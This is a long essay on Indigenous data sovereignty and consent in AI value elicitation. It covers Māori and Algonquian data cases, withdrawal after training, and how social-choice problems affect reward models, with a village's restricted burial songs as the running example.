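- The preamble explains why Te Hiku doesn't simply publish everything. Most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so open release would mainly help outsiders.
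- Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, and users' intentions must fit Māori customs and values.
- Users may not use the tools for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language data, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that they must sign a legally binding agreement to this effect.
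- People who submit data for processing remain its guardians and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* applies the same rule to uploaded recordings.
- In Rongo, recordings stay on the learner's phone unless the learner shares them. Te Hiku Media then becomes guardian of the recording and the learner's scores, and may use them to improve its models or for Māori-led research on pronunciation.
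- Te Hiku calls the licence a "living license" and can revise it. Nobody else may adopt it without approval.

Te Hiku can change its licence to respond to uses that nobody foresaw, but people who share recordings therefore accept terms they haven't seen. They rely more on their trust in Te Hiku as guardian than on the wording of the licence. Outsiders running a futures study have not earned that trust, so the study's terms should allow researchers to narrow the permitted uses later but require them to ask participants again before widening them.

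Azin and colleagues report that Te Hiku rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings. Jones objected that such companies would sell the language back to people whose grandparents had been beaten by teachers for speaking it. When Te Hiku spoke out against Lionbridge, a firm that collects speech data, Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work but noted that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest, presumably because it was developing language technology itself. A guardian may well have a commercial stake in refusing others, and should declare it.

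Te Hiku does grant some requests. It has worked with a Māori-led education company on a pronunciation app, and a Cook Islands researcher used the Māori data as a base for a speech model that reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of Cook Islands recordings. Te Hiku also let a New Zealand government lab use the licence for cultural content, as Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes.

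### What New Zealand law protects

The law protects individuals and signed agreements better than it protects peoples. New Zealand's Privacy Act gives a Māori interviewee rights over personal information, but Kukutai notes that the Act recognises no collective right to privacy and that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law. Copyright can protect a particular recording, but not the knowledge in it. Waatea News' *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (June 2026) reports that Māori experts warn that ordinary intellectual property law can't adequately protect songs, prayers and genealogies from use in AI.

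The law also recognises the Māori language as a taonga, or treasure, and the Treaty of Waitangi (1840) upholds Māori authority over such treasures. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) adds that any regulation of AI would have to meet Treaty obligations and be consistent with a Supreme Court finding that tikanga, or Māori customary law, is part of the common law. A judge could therefore consider tikanga in a dispute over recordings, but this by no means guarantees that the licence would bind a foreign company that never agreed to it.

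Contracts fill some of the gap. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes an agreement between Microsoft and the office of the Māori Trustee to store Māori data within New Zealand under a Māori governance framework. Tukaki (2026) reports in *AI ON OUR TERMS* that in September 2026 the Labour Party promised an Office of AI and protections for creators if it won that year's election, but nobody can sue to enforce a campaign promise.

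### The Algonquian dictionaries

The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project has spent more than twenty years building online dictionaries, verb guides and recordings with speakers of related Indigenous languages, mostly in Canada. In 2023 it dealt with two academic teams that wanted its data for AI.

Linguists at a European university asked for permission. They were studying how word forms change and wanted to look beyond Indo-European languages. With the project's help, they drew up a restrictive agreement and submitted it to the Indigenous group concerned. The group declined, and the linguists left Algonquian languages out of their research.

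The group refused because another team had taken language data without permission. A computer science professor had tried to recruit Indigenous organisations and scholars for work on machine translation, but they said they weren't interested. The professor's students then asked for full access to one language's databases. The dictionary's administrators told them to get the language group's permission, but the team extracted all the dictionary's trilingual example sentences anyway. In October, with one of the dictionary's Indigenous editors in the audience, the team presented the results at a conference and described the work as a collaboration with the Indigenous group.

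The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's editors wrote to the team, demanding that it delete the data from every repository, collection and backup and stop calling the project a collaboration. Azin and colleagues present this as an example of CARE in practice. It shows a community asserting authority, but it is unclear whether the team complied, and the demand did not specifically mention the models the team had trained.

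The project now displays the notice "Data-mining and scraping strictly prohibited" on its credit pages. An earlier version prohibited mining only "without permission", but the project had nobody to handle the requests. Case-by-case consent takes staff time, and a community that can't pay for it may have to refuse everyone, including careful researchers like the European linguists.

The Blackfoot dictionary's *Copyright* page, on the same web domain, also forbids mining but lets anyone use the material to teach or learn the language and culture. Other uses require permission from whoever contributed the item. Individuals therefore decide, whereas under OCAP the First Nation would.

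### Which lessons carry over to values

These cases concern language and health data rather than a people's hopes for AI, so they support some parts of a consent procedure better than others.

Of the lessons from the Havasupai case, the one about later uses applies most directly here, because a transcript is even easier to copy and reuse than a blood sample. The lesson about possession also applies, because nobody can be sure of returning every copy of a file, whereas the university could return the blood samples.

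Collective authority applies to only some of what participants share. The village has a strong claim to control a burial song and the rules for teaching it. Its claim to control the grandmother's opinion that children spend too long on their phones is much weaker, because a council that vetoed its members' opinions would be censoring them.

Te Hiku's contributors read prepared sentences, while a person in a two-hour interview can't know beforehand what they will say. The grandmother should therefore consent twice, once before the interview and again after going through the transcript. The interviewer should also ask her then which passages involve other people's knowledge.

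Speech recognition needs hundreds of hours of recordings, but a value specification may need only a sentence, such as "If a child from this village asks about a burial song, suggest an older relative who could teach it." The village could give a developer that sentence and keep the interview recordings. A people that keeps strict control over its recordings may therefore give up less in value specification than in speech technology.

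### A consent procedure for a futures study

Researchers should find out who can authorise the study before they recruit anyone. In slides for researchers, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona asks whether the people involved are "in a position to make decisions" that affect everyone in the group. A job title doesn't establish that someone has this authority. In a case from 2023, an employee of an Indigenous organisation signed a contract with a web design company to improve a database of oral stories without knowing how the database worked. The company copied the stories from the public site, rebuilt the database with many mistakes and put it on a commercial server. In the village, the council might approve the study as a whole, while the women who teach the songs decide what researchers may record about the songs. The agreement should state who gave each permission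 and why they had the authority to give it.

The agreement should also treat research, evaluation and training as separate uses, each with its own yes or no:

- Research means that named people analyse the interviews and publish findings. The village sees quotations before publication, since neighbours may recognise the speaker.
- Evaluation means that someone turns the findings into questions and checks a model's answers. The village can keep the questions and release only the scores. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives the questions during the test, so the contract must forbid it to store or train on them.
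- Training means that a developer uses the material to change a model. This needs the most explicit permission, because it is the hardest to undo. It should cover a named model or a fixed period, with a new decision before release.

Consent to research must never count as consent to AI training. The village could also let a developer use a written rule while refusing access to the interviews it was based on.

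Before recording anything, researchers should agree with participants on what they will never record. The women might rule out the words and melodies of the songs, the names of the recently dead and the sites of certain rites. If the grandmother starts to sing, the interviewer stops the recording and writes only that she sang. Azin and colleagues took a similar precaution. They worked from published literature and say they deliberately left out sacred and undocumented knowledge. An AI interviewer is a poor choice for these subjects because it may send the words to a company before anyone can decide to leave them out.

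The village, or a body it chooses, should hold the original recordings, and researchers can work on copies that they must delete by an agreed date. Mahelona advises against storing recordings at universities unless Indigenous representatives have "the keys" and oversee access, and against using free online services at all. Small communities may need technical help. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a network that will let Māori organisations store data independently of government sites.

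The project must also benefit the village. Mahelona recommends that the Indigenous group receive the project's funds and pay the other partners, and says that benefits should go beyond "another research project and another publication". The village might want the recordings for its own archive, wages for the aunts' teaching time, or a say in how the developer words the final rule. The agreement should set in advance the village's share of any money the developer earns from the material.

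### What withdrawal can mean before and after training

People should be able to change their minds, but a developer whose consent form promises deletion "at any time" cannot always keep that promise, because the effect of withdrawing depends on what has already been done with the interview.

| Stage | What researchers or developers can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before analysis | Return or delete the recording and transcript | What the interviewer remembers |
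| After someone has written a rule from it | Remove the quotations and check whether other interviews support the rule | The rule, if they do |
| After someone has used it in a test | Retire the questions | Decisions that the developer based on earlier scores |
| After a reward model has learned from it | Delete the data and train the reward model again | Any chatbot that the old reward model helped to train |
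| After a chatbot has learned from it | Leave it out of the next model, or retrain from a version saved before the interview went in | Its influence on models already in use, and on copies that other people have downloaded |

Developers can plan ahead to reduce the retraining needed when people withdraw their data. Suppose a developer divides its preference data into 20 equal parts, trains a small reward model on each, and averages their scores. To remove one person's data, it needs to retrain only one of the 20 models, which is about 5% of the work. But if the village's interviews are scattered across all 20 parts, a collective withdrawal means retraining every model, so the developer should keep each community's material together. However, retraining the reward models doesn't remove the data's influence from a chatbot that has already learned from the averaged scores.

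Researchers have also developed ways to adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. These methods require less computation than retraining, but it is hard to prove that they remove every trace of the data. A filter that blocks the words of a song may stop most users from seeing them, but the model may still contain them. The consent form should therefore describe filtering as suppression rather than deletion.

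An honest consent form would give the date training starts as the last day for full withdrawal and describe what the developer will do for anyone who withdraws later. It should also separate personal from collective withdrawal. The grandmother can withdraw her own interview without asking the council. If the council withdraws its permission, researchers must stop using shared knowledge from every interview, but participants can choose to leave their personal opinions in the study.

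### Objections to collective control

A licence can't physically stop anyone from copying a website, and someone who scrapes it never signs anything. The students who took the Algonquian sentences knew they needed permission. Katharina Ruckstuhl calls the attitude behind such conduct "datum nullius", after terra nullius, the colonial fiction that Indigenous land belonged to nobody.

Licences work best together with other controls. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities that manage shared forests and fisheries for a long time tend to monitor use and punish violations in proportion to their seriousness. He adds that a system's design can enforce rules, for example by controlling access. The village could require a login, record who opens each file, and respond to misuse with a warning, loss of access,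 a public complaint and finally a lawsuit. A login may also help in court. Mondaq's *Understanding copyright and privacy issues related to data scraping* reports that Canadian courts have ruled against scraping that got around technical protections.

Interviews are also easier to protect than a dictionary because they can stay offline, while a dictionary has to be available to learners. The greater risk is that a company will receive the interviews legitimately and then secretly train on them, because the village can't inspect its training data. The village should keep the interviews and share only the rules if it doesn't trust a company to allow an independent audit.

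Collective authority can also silence people. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* quotes Māori data sovereignty principles that say collective rights will prevail over individual rights "in some contexts". A council could use such a principle to suppress the account of the girl who dreads afternoons in her aunt's kitchen. To prevent this, projects should limit the council's veto to shared knowledge, withhold individual transcripts from the council, and let anyone speak privately about their own life. People should also be free to decline to take part even if the council has agreed.

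This line will sometimes be hard to draw, since the girl can hardly complain about the kitchen without revealing something about how the aunt teaches. Researchers could keep her complaint and leave out the details of the songs. If the council refuses the whole study, researchers should not run it in the village under another name. The girl would still be free to answer a general survey or give her own opinion to a developer, who could not present it as the village's view. Respecting a collective refusal would still have a real drawback, because some dissent would be lost.

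Sometimes it is unclear which body has authority. Taiuru writes that no single group represents all Māori, that tribes are independent of each other, and that most don't elect their representatives. Hapū, the smaller kin groups within a tribe, often have the closest ties to a place but fewer resources to manage data. Researchers should go to the group that holds the knowledge, even if a larger body is easier to find. If several groups hold it, researchers should ask each one. Kukutai describes a "Multiple communities" label that can mark such material. If two bodies disagree, a developer should limit itself to uses it can reverse and leave the disputed material out of training, because it could otherwise settle the dispute by acting before the two bodies do.

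The most serious objection is that strict control may leave a people out of AI altogether. The European linguists' research will not cover Algonquian languages. If models don't work in Māori, people have another reason to use English. Kevin Scannell, who works on Irish language technology, warns that a community's own website is no substitute for having the language on everybody's phone. Te Hiku expects to need agreements with large technology companies eventually.

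Communities can keep control of their data without being absent from AI, however, because they can build tools themselves. Jones said in RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) that global companies work to a much lower standard for Māori pronunciation than Te Hiku does. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a translation and voice platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Hula speakers run and govern the platform, and elders review the translations. But most peoples are smaller than the Māori and have fewer data scientists, and Jason Edward Lewis, who works on Indigenous AI, thinks Te Hiku benefited from "happy accidents" that few others can expect.

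A people may also prefer being left out of AI systems to having its knowledge misused, and *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* treats refusal as a legitimate choice. But a village's refusal to take part in a study of values doesn't stop a chatbot from answering questions about them. If a girl from the village asks about the burial songs, the chatbot will answer using whatever it has learned from other sources. A developer whose request was refused should therefore not invent a position for the village. It can have the model say that it doesn't know the village's customs and suggest that the girl ask someone there, which reveals nothing about the songs.

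## Combining values that conflict

Suppose that everyone has consented to take part, and a developer needs one rule for what a chatbot should do when someone asks about a local custom. Under rule X the chatbot explains the custom in full, under Y it gives a short outline, and under Z it suggests a person to ask. Of the people consulted, 40% rank the rules X, Y, Z. Another 35% rank them Y, Z, X because they think a full explanation reveals too much. The remaining 25% rank them Z, X, Y because they would like people to ask a neighbour but think a short outline is worse than a full explanation.

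Each of these rankings makes sense, but the majority preferences form a cycle. X beats Y by 65% to 35%, Y beats Z by 75% to 25%, and Z beats X by 60% to 40%. Whichever rule the developer adopts, most people would prefer one of the others. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet.

The developer could instead score each rule by adding the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other two. This total is the rule's Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. X scores 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05, Y scores 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10, and Z scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. Y wins, although 65% of people prefer X to Y.

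### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such trouble. He considered rules that turn the rankings of a finite group of people, over at least three options, into one collective ranking, and he set four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings and never produces a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it comes higher in the collective ranking.
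- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences settle the outcome every time.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs breaks the first, and Borda scoring breaks the third. Under Borda scoring, X beats Y if the developer drops Z from the list, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide the winner.

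Majority preferences never form a cycle when the options lie along a line, such as how formal a chatbot should be, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. It is less clear how common cycles are in other cases. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows. The number of options must matter too, because if people rank just three options at random, the chance stays near 9% no matter how many people take part. And a cycle among dozens of possible answers may not involve the ones people like best.

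### Why a pooled reward model ranks answers as Borda does

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to all raters' pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda scores, as an election using the Borda count would. The result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that there is plenty of data, and that the model can give each answer any score.

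This happens because the developer fits the rewards by adjusting them until each answer's predicted wins, added up over all the other answers, equal its actual wins. X's predicted chances of beating Y and of beating Z must add up to 1.05, its Borda score. Since an answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. In the example, the rewards are about 0.07 for X, 0.13 for Y and −0.20 for Z.

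| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 65% | 48% |
| Y over Z | 75% | 58% |
| Z over X | 60% | 43% |

The model gets two of the three majority preferences wrong. Any single ranking would get at least one wrong, because the three preferences form a cycle.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Borda scoring favours compromises that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, though critics think this rewards blandness. Borda scoring also never places an answer above one that everybody prefers. Real reward models can lose that guarantee because they score answers by features that many answers share, so a change that improves the fit on other answers can reverse a unanimous judgement. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm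 for reward models that add up weighted features, and it makes fewer such mistakes than the standard method.

Near-duplicate answers also affect the result. If the list contains two versions of Y that everyone likes equally, X scores 1.70 and each version of Y scores 1.60, so X wins. This matters in practice because language models tend to repeat an answer in different words. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must first decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

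Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If a quarter of X's supporters, or 10% of all raters, falsely put Y last, the scores become 1.05 for X, 1.00 for Y and 0.95 for Z, and X wins. If all of X's supporters did so, Z, the rule they like least, would win.

### How pooling loses strength and standing

Suppose 90% of raters mildly prefer that a chatbot recite a village's burial songs on request. The songs belong to the other 10%, who forbid it. These preferences can't form a cycle because there are only two options. But a reward model trained on the pooled ratings will score reciting above refusing, and a chatbot trained on that model will recite the songs.

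The comparisons don't show how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money. In the case of the songs, if reciting gives 90 people 1 point each and takes away 50 points from each of the other 10 (the numbers are invented), the group loses 410 points overall.

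*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large such losses can get. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method achieves, in the worst case. It depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. When β is high, someone who slightly prefers an answer picks it almost as often as someone who loves it, so choices reveal little about how strong a preference is. For large β, standard reward-model training has a distortion of at least about β, while the best possible method has a distortion of about β/2. At β = 5, even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the highest achievable average satisfaction.

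Measuring how strongly people feel would save the songs in this example, but only because the village makes up a tenth of the raters. If it made up 0.1%, reciting the songs would gain 999 points and lose 50 for every 1,000 raters. Adding outsiders would reverse the result without changing the villagers' objection. The villagers object partly because reciting the songs would hurt them, but also because the songs are theirs and outsiders have no standing to decide, and no measurement of feelings captures that second reason.

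### What interviews add and why they make combining harder

An interviewer can ask people for their reasons, which can reveal a better option that no method of counting votes for X, Y and Z could produce. For example, the 25% who put the short outline last might fear that it would mislead people. An outline that states what it leaves out and whom to ask might suit them, and perhaps the other groups too.

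People can also tell an interviewer what they could and couldn't accept, and whether they are expressing a wish for themselves, an opinion about what would be good for everyone, or a claim about whose decision it is. The grandmother was making the last kind of claim when a student wanted the words of a song and she said that the decision wasn't hers alone.

However, accounts like hers are not rankings, so to count her in a vote, a researcher must guess how she would rank rules she never saw. Another researcher might guess differently. A ranking can't include her remark about who should decide. It is also hard to compare how strongly people feel. One person says she would rather the chatbot didn't recite the songs, and another says it would break her heart if it did, but they may mind equally and just talk differently. Giving everyone 100 points to divide among the issues puts their feelings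 on one scale only by assuming that everyone cares the same amount in total.

Comparisons can provide some information about how strongly people hold their preferences, without interviews. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between two passionate camps, while one comparison per person is not. A developer must still decide how to use this information. Suppose one answer gives everyone a satisfaction of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Taking one person from each half, adding their scores gives 4 for both answers, but multiplying them gives 4 for the first and 3 for the second. People's values also differ on whether to add or multiply.

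### Voting rules with stated properties

No rule has every desirable property, so a developer could choose one for the properties it has. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability such that no other choice, or mixture of choices, would beat it on average. In the example, it picks X with probability 50%, Y with 20% and Z with 30%, so Borda's winner comes up least often. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, applies the same idea to chatbots and achieves the lowest possible distortion in the analysis by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang.

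A lottery does not protect the burial songs. A majority favors reciting them, so the lottery gives reciting a probability of 100%. Even if it did split the probability, a chatbot that recited a restricted song in one conversation out of ten would still make it public. A lottery works better for questions like which novel to recommend, where variety does no harm.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. For example, 30% of voters can block a statement if all of them prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. The researchers simulated voters with ChatGPT and found that familiar voting rules could pick statements that a sizeable minority would have blocked. Compromise statements written by a language model did well, but they did much worse when the model was poorly matched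 to the population.

Under this voting rule, whether the songs may be recited depends on who writes the list of candidate rules. Suppose the villagers make up 10% of voters. If five of 100 candidates allow reciting, they can block all five, but if 30 allow it, they can block only the worst few. If they make up 0.1% of voters, they can block almost nothing. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must broadly accept the source of the candidates, so the problem of choosing the candidate set remains.

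A developer can keep a record of the losing side's reasons, whatever rule it uses. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions so that later judges can use them.

### Several reward models instead of one

A developer could also train several reward models that rank answers differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the weighted share of models that rank an answer higher should match the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer that a grieving person receive a secular reply, models with 70% of the total weight should rank that reply higher. The method doesn't require data on who gave which judgement or which groups they belong to.

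Finding a perfect set of models is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. The number of models needed depends on how much error the developer will accept, not on the number of annotators. The researchers trained one model at a time, each on the disagreement that the earlier models had failed to match. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used scores from AI models instead of human judgements. Two to four small models often matched the votes better than any single model that always backs one answer could, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

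That standard is fairly easy to meet, because a single Bradley–Terry model also predicts vote shares. The advantage of several models is that the developer can train a separate chatbot on each, then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. This suits the prompt about grief, where a religious or a secular reply could be appropriate. But with random selection, a chatbot would recite the burial songs in nine out of ten conversations.

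Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population without losing much accuracy. Doing so could keep out extreme views, but if a tenth of annotators disagreed with everyone else on nearly every question, the model representing them would disagree with about 90% of people and might also be removed. The researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects.

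### Statements that opposed groups both support

Bridging rules identify statements that opposed groups both accept. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, explains the simplest version. Researchers measure the share of each group that agrees with each statement, then rank the statements by their lowest share. A statement accepted by 95% of one group and 40% of the other scores 40. A statement accepted by 70% and 65% scores 65 and ranks higher, even if the first group is nine times larger than the second.

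If the villagers count as a group, this rule protects the songs. Permission to recite scores 0, because none of them accept it. But the protection depends on which groups are listed. Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, groups people who vote alike, and a few villagers among thousands of users are unlikely to form a group of their own. The rule also gives every listed group a near-veto, including one that wants to exclude its neighbours.

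Critics also suspect that bridging favours vague statements. A public constitution-writing exercise that used bridging produced the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives some evidence against this suspicion. In data from Polis and from group discussions, highly ambiguous statements did not win over opponents, and they made supporters less enthusiastic. Vagueness therefore seems to be a poor way to build agreement, though a vague principle can still be adopted if nobody has a reason to reject it.

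### The moral graph

The moral graph records which value people judge wiser in a given situation, rather than which they prefer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and politics. Each person chose one of three situations, such as the Christian girl's question about abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what a chatbot should pay attention to, then summarised their answer on a card they could edit. One card was about whether the chatbot could help someone find people in their life with more wisdom and experience, which is close to what the grandmother wanted.

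GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair place.

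The ranking may favor values held by people with relevant experience. Participants in 60 interviews mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is one value in one study, but it suggests that a method can draw on the knowledge of people with direct experience without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are.

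However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to the storytelling. Showing half the participants a story about the opposite change would test this. A majority also had to approve each arrow, so the method still relies on votes.

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, which they left out, and they acknowledge that their method can't resolve conflicts in which one side must lose. For these they suggest separate models or an ordinary vote. In the case of the songs, most people might agree that helping the girl find a teacher is wiser than giving her complete information. But if the student still wants the words and the family still refuses, agreeing on what is wiser doesn't settle the matter, because people can think the family is unwise to refuse and still think it has the right to.

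### Separate settings for separate communities

If groups want different things, a chatbot could behave differently with each. When two equally large groups prefer opposite answers, giving each group its preferred answer pleases everyone, rather than the half of users that any single answer would please. But people belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no memberships can produce 1,024 combinations, most of which will contain too few people to learn from.

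Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this problem with a method that keeps a running mixture of answers for each group, combines the mixtures of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after the user makes a single comparison. It guarantees every group at once the level of satisfaction that Nash learning guarantees the population as a whole. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

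The coffee test is an easy case because nobody minds what other people drink. The other test, on six answers to one question, used ratings made up by a language model. The method's accuracy for a group also depends on how many of its members have answered. A group that makes up 0.1% of users will have contributed about 1,000 comparisons after a million users have taken part. The developer must know each user's group, which some people would rather not tell a company.

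Communities could go further and run their own models. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes small models that Indigenous communities would own, govern and train on their own languages and oral histories. A model labelled "sovereign" is not necessarily owned or governed by a community, though. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), companies also sell multilingual models under that label, and demand for them can sustain an exploitative market in data work.

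Neither approach protects the songs from outsiders. The village's chatbot would send the girl to her aunt, but the student in the city would still get the words from a chatbot that follows the city's preferences. The villagers' claim applies to the song no matter who asks for it, so a setting that depends on who is asking doesn't satisfy it.

### Taking some questions out of the vote

Societies leave some decisions to particular people or groups instead of combining everyone's preferences. A hospital, for example, accepts a patient's refusal of surgery without polling the other patients. A developer could likewise ask who is entitled to decide a question before counting votes. Users would decide the tone of their own letters, the village would decide about its songs, and the developer would use one of the voting methods for the remaining questions.

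The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that rights of this kind can conflict with unanimous wishes. Suppose two people each have the right to settle one matter of their own, but each cares more about what the other does. If both use their rights as they please, they can end up with a result that both like less than another one. They may be able to reach the result they both prefer by bargaining, but the rights alone won't produce it.

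Authority to control, one of the CARE principles of Indigenous data governance, is a claim of this kind. Azin and colleagues describe the underlying right as an inherent one over the collection, access and use of data about a people's lands, cultures and knowledge. On this view, the village's refusal is a decision by the body entitled to make it, not a very strong preference that the developer should weigh against the preferences of others.

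Treating the claim as a preference shows why the distinction matters. For a people that makes up 0.1% of raters to outvote everyone else, each member's vote would have to count about a thousand times. That weight would also let them decide how chatbots format spreadsheets. The developer could apply the extra weight only to questions about the songs, but a weight that is always large enough to win on one subject, however many people disagree, amounts to authority over that subject.

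Voting methods also take the list of voters as given, but here people disagree about who should be on it. Many Indigenous peoples are minorities on their own lands because of colonisation. If a developer counts everybody who now lives there, or everybody who uses its chatbot, the majority benefits from that history.

The claim also covers only who decides. The village might still let chatbots explain the songs, or even recite some of them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly argue that users and communities should keep the power to decide what goals a system pursues, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. They would also give individuals this power, so their argument doesn't show that a village may overrule its own members.

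### How far a community's authority extends

One objection is that the claim has no clear limits. Brown and colleagues call on institutions to recognise all data concerning Indigenous peoples as Indigenous data. That may be a sensible rule for a university archive, but if it governed what chatbots may discuss, a council could block questions about its own spending, or stop the girl from getting advice about her afternoons in her aunt's kitchen.

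Under a narrower test, a community would have authority over something only if it made and maintains it and its own customs restrict who may share it. The words of the burial songs meet both conditions. The songs' purpose meets only the first, since the grandmother was happy for a chatbot to explain it. The council's accounts fail the second, because a custom of hiding them would protect officials rather than a shared practice. The community's authority should also give way in an emergency. If a child has eaten a poisonous berry and the best account of the remedy is restricted plant lore, the chatbot should give the remedy. The 90% who would like to hear a song have no comparable need.

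It is also unclear how a village's authority could bind a company on another continent. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of debates about sovereignty over AI, argues that anyone who claims jurisdiction must specify how legal authority extends to the technology and whose autonomy it protects. Without a law or a contract, the village's decision takes effect only if the developer chooses to write it into the chatbot's rules, even if the villagers consider their right inherent.

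Asking whose autonomy a claim protects helps developers judge rival claims by governments. A state might also invoke sovereignty to stop chatbots from discussing how it treats the village. A developer can respect the village's decision about its songs without accepting the state's demand, because accepting it would protect officials from the people they govern.

Jurisdictions can conflict even when each is legitimate. Suppose two villages share a song, and one allows a chatbot to recite it while the other forbids it. If permission from either village is enough, the more permissive one decides for both. If the chatbot needs permission from both, either village can block the other indefinitely. The stricter rule is safer for now, as it is with disputed training material. But it gives people a reason to invent claims to jurisdiction, so there must be some way to test them.

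Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, which Garrido-Merchán applies to AI, suggest how. They include clear boundaries around the resource and its community, quick, inexpensive local ways to resolve disputes, and several levels of organisation. Families could decide who learns a song, a joint committee of the two villages could decide about recordings, and a regional body could deal with AI companies. Ostrom's principles also include outside recognition of a community's right to organise itself, which a developer could offer by treating the committee's decisions as final. Her evidence came mostly from groups that shared resources such as pastures and fisheries, where members could watch one another. It is much harder to see what a chatbot tells strangers.

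Many users belong to several communities. The granddaughter who moved to the city might be a villager, a nurse and a member of a church that disapproves of the old funeral rites. Brodkey and colleagues' method would give her a mixture that suits all three groups reasonably well. This is fine for advice about cooking or careers, but averaging doesn't work for questions of authority. If the village forbids reciting the song and her church has no objection, the chatbot shouldn't compromise by reciting part of it.

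The conflict is easier to resolve if jurisdiction depends on what the question is about and not on who is asking. The village's rule would then cover the songs whether the user is the granddaughter, the student or a tourist, and the granddaughter could still ask about her work, her faith or her doubts about the funeral rites. But this treats her as an outsider, when the village's own customs may entitle her to learn the song. A chatbot could make an exception only if it could check who belongs to the village, which would require a register of members that the village might not want any company to hold. It would be safer for the chatbot to tell her what it tells everyone else and suggest that she call an older relative, who will know she belongs to the village.

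## Turning what people said into model rules and tests

Suppose the women who teach the burial songs let a developer use a written rule about the songs, but not the interviews behind it. Someone then has to turn the grandmother's story about a girl, an aunt and a kitchen into a rule that a chatbot can apply when a stranger asks a question nobody in the village thought of. The writers will add to her story and leave parts out, so they should record each change and let the village check the result.

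### From the transcript to a draft rule

The first step is to code the transcript, keeping what people asked for separate from why they asked for it. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants discussed AI-generated images of objects that mattered to them, such as a guide cane. One criterion was that an image of the cane must not show a wooden walking stick. The justification was that people shouldn't confuse it with something that mostly sighted people use.

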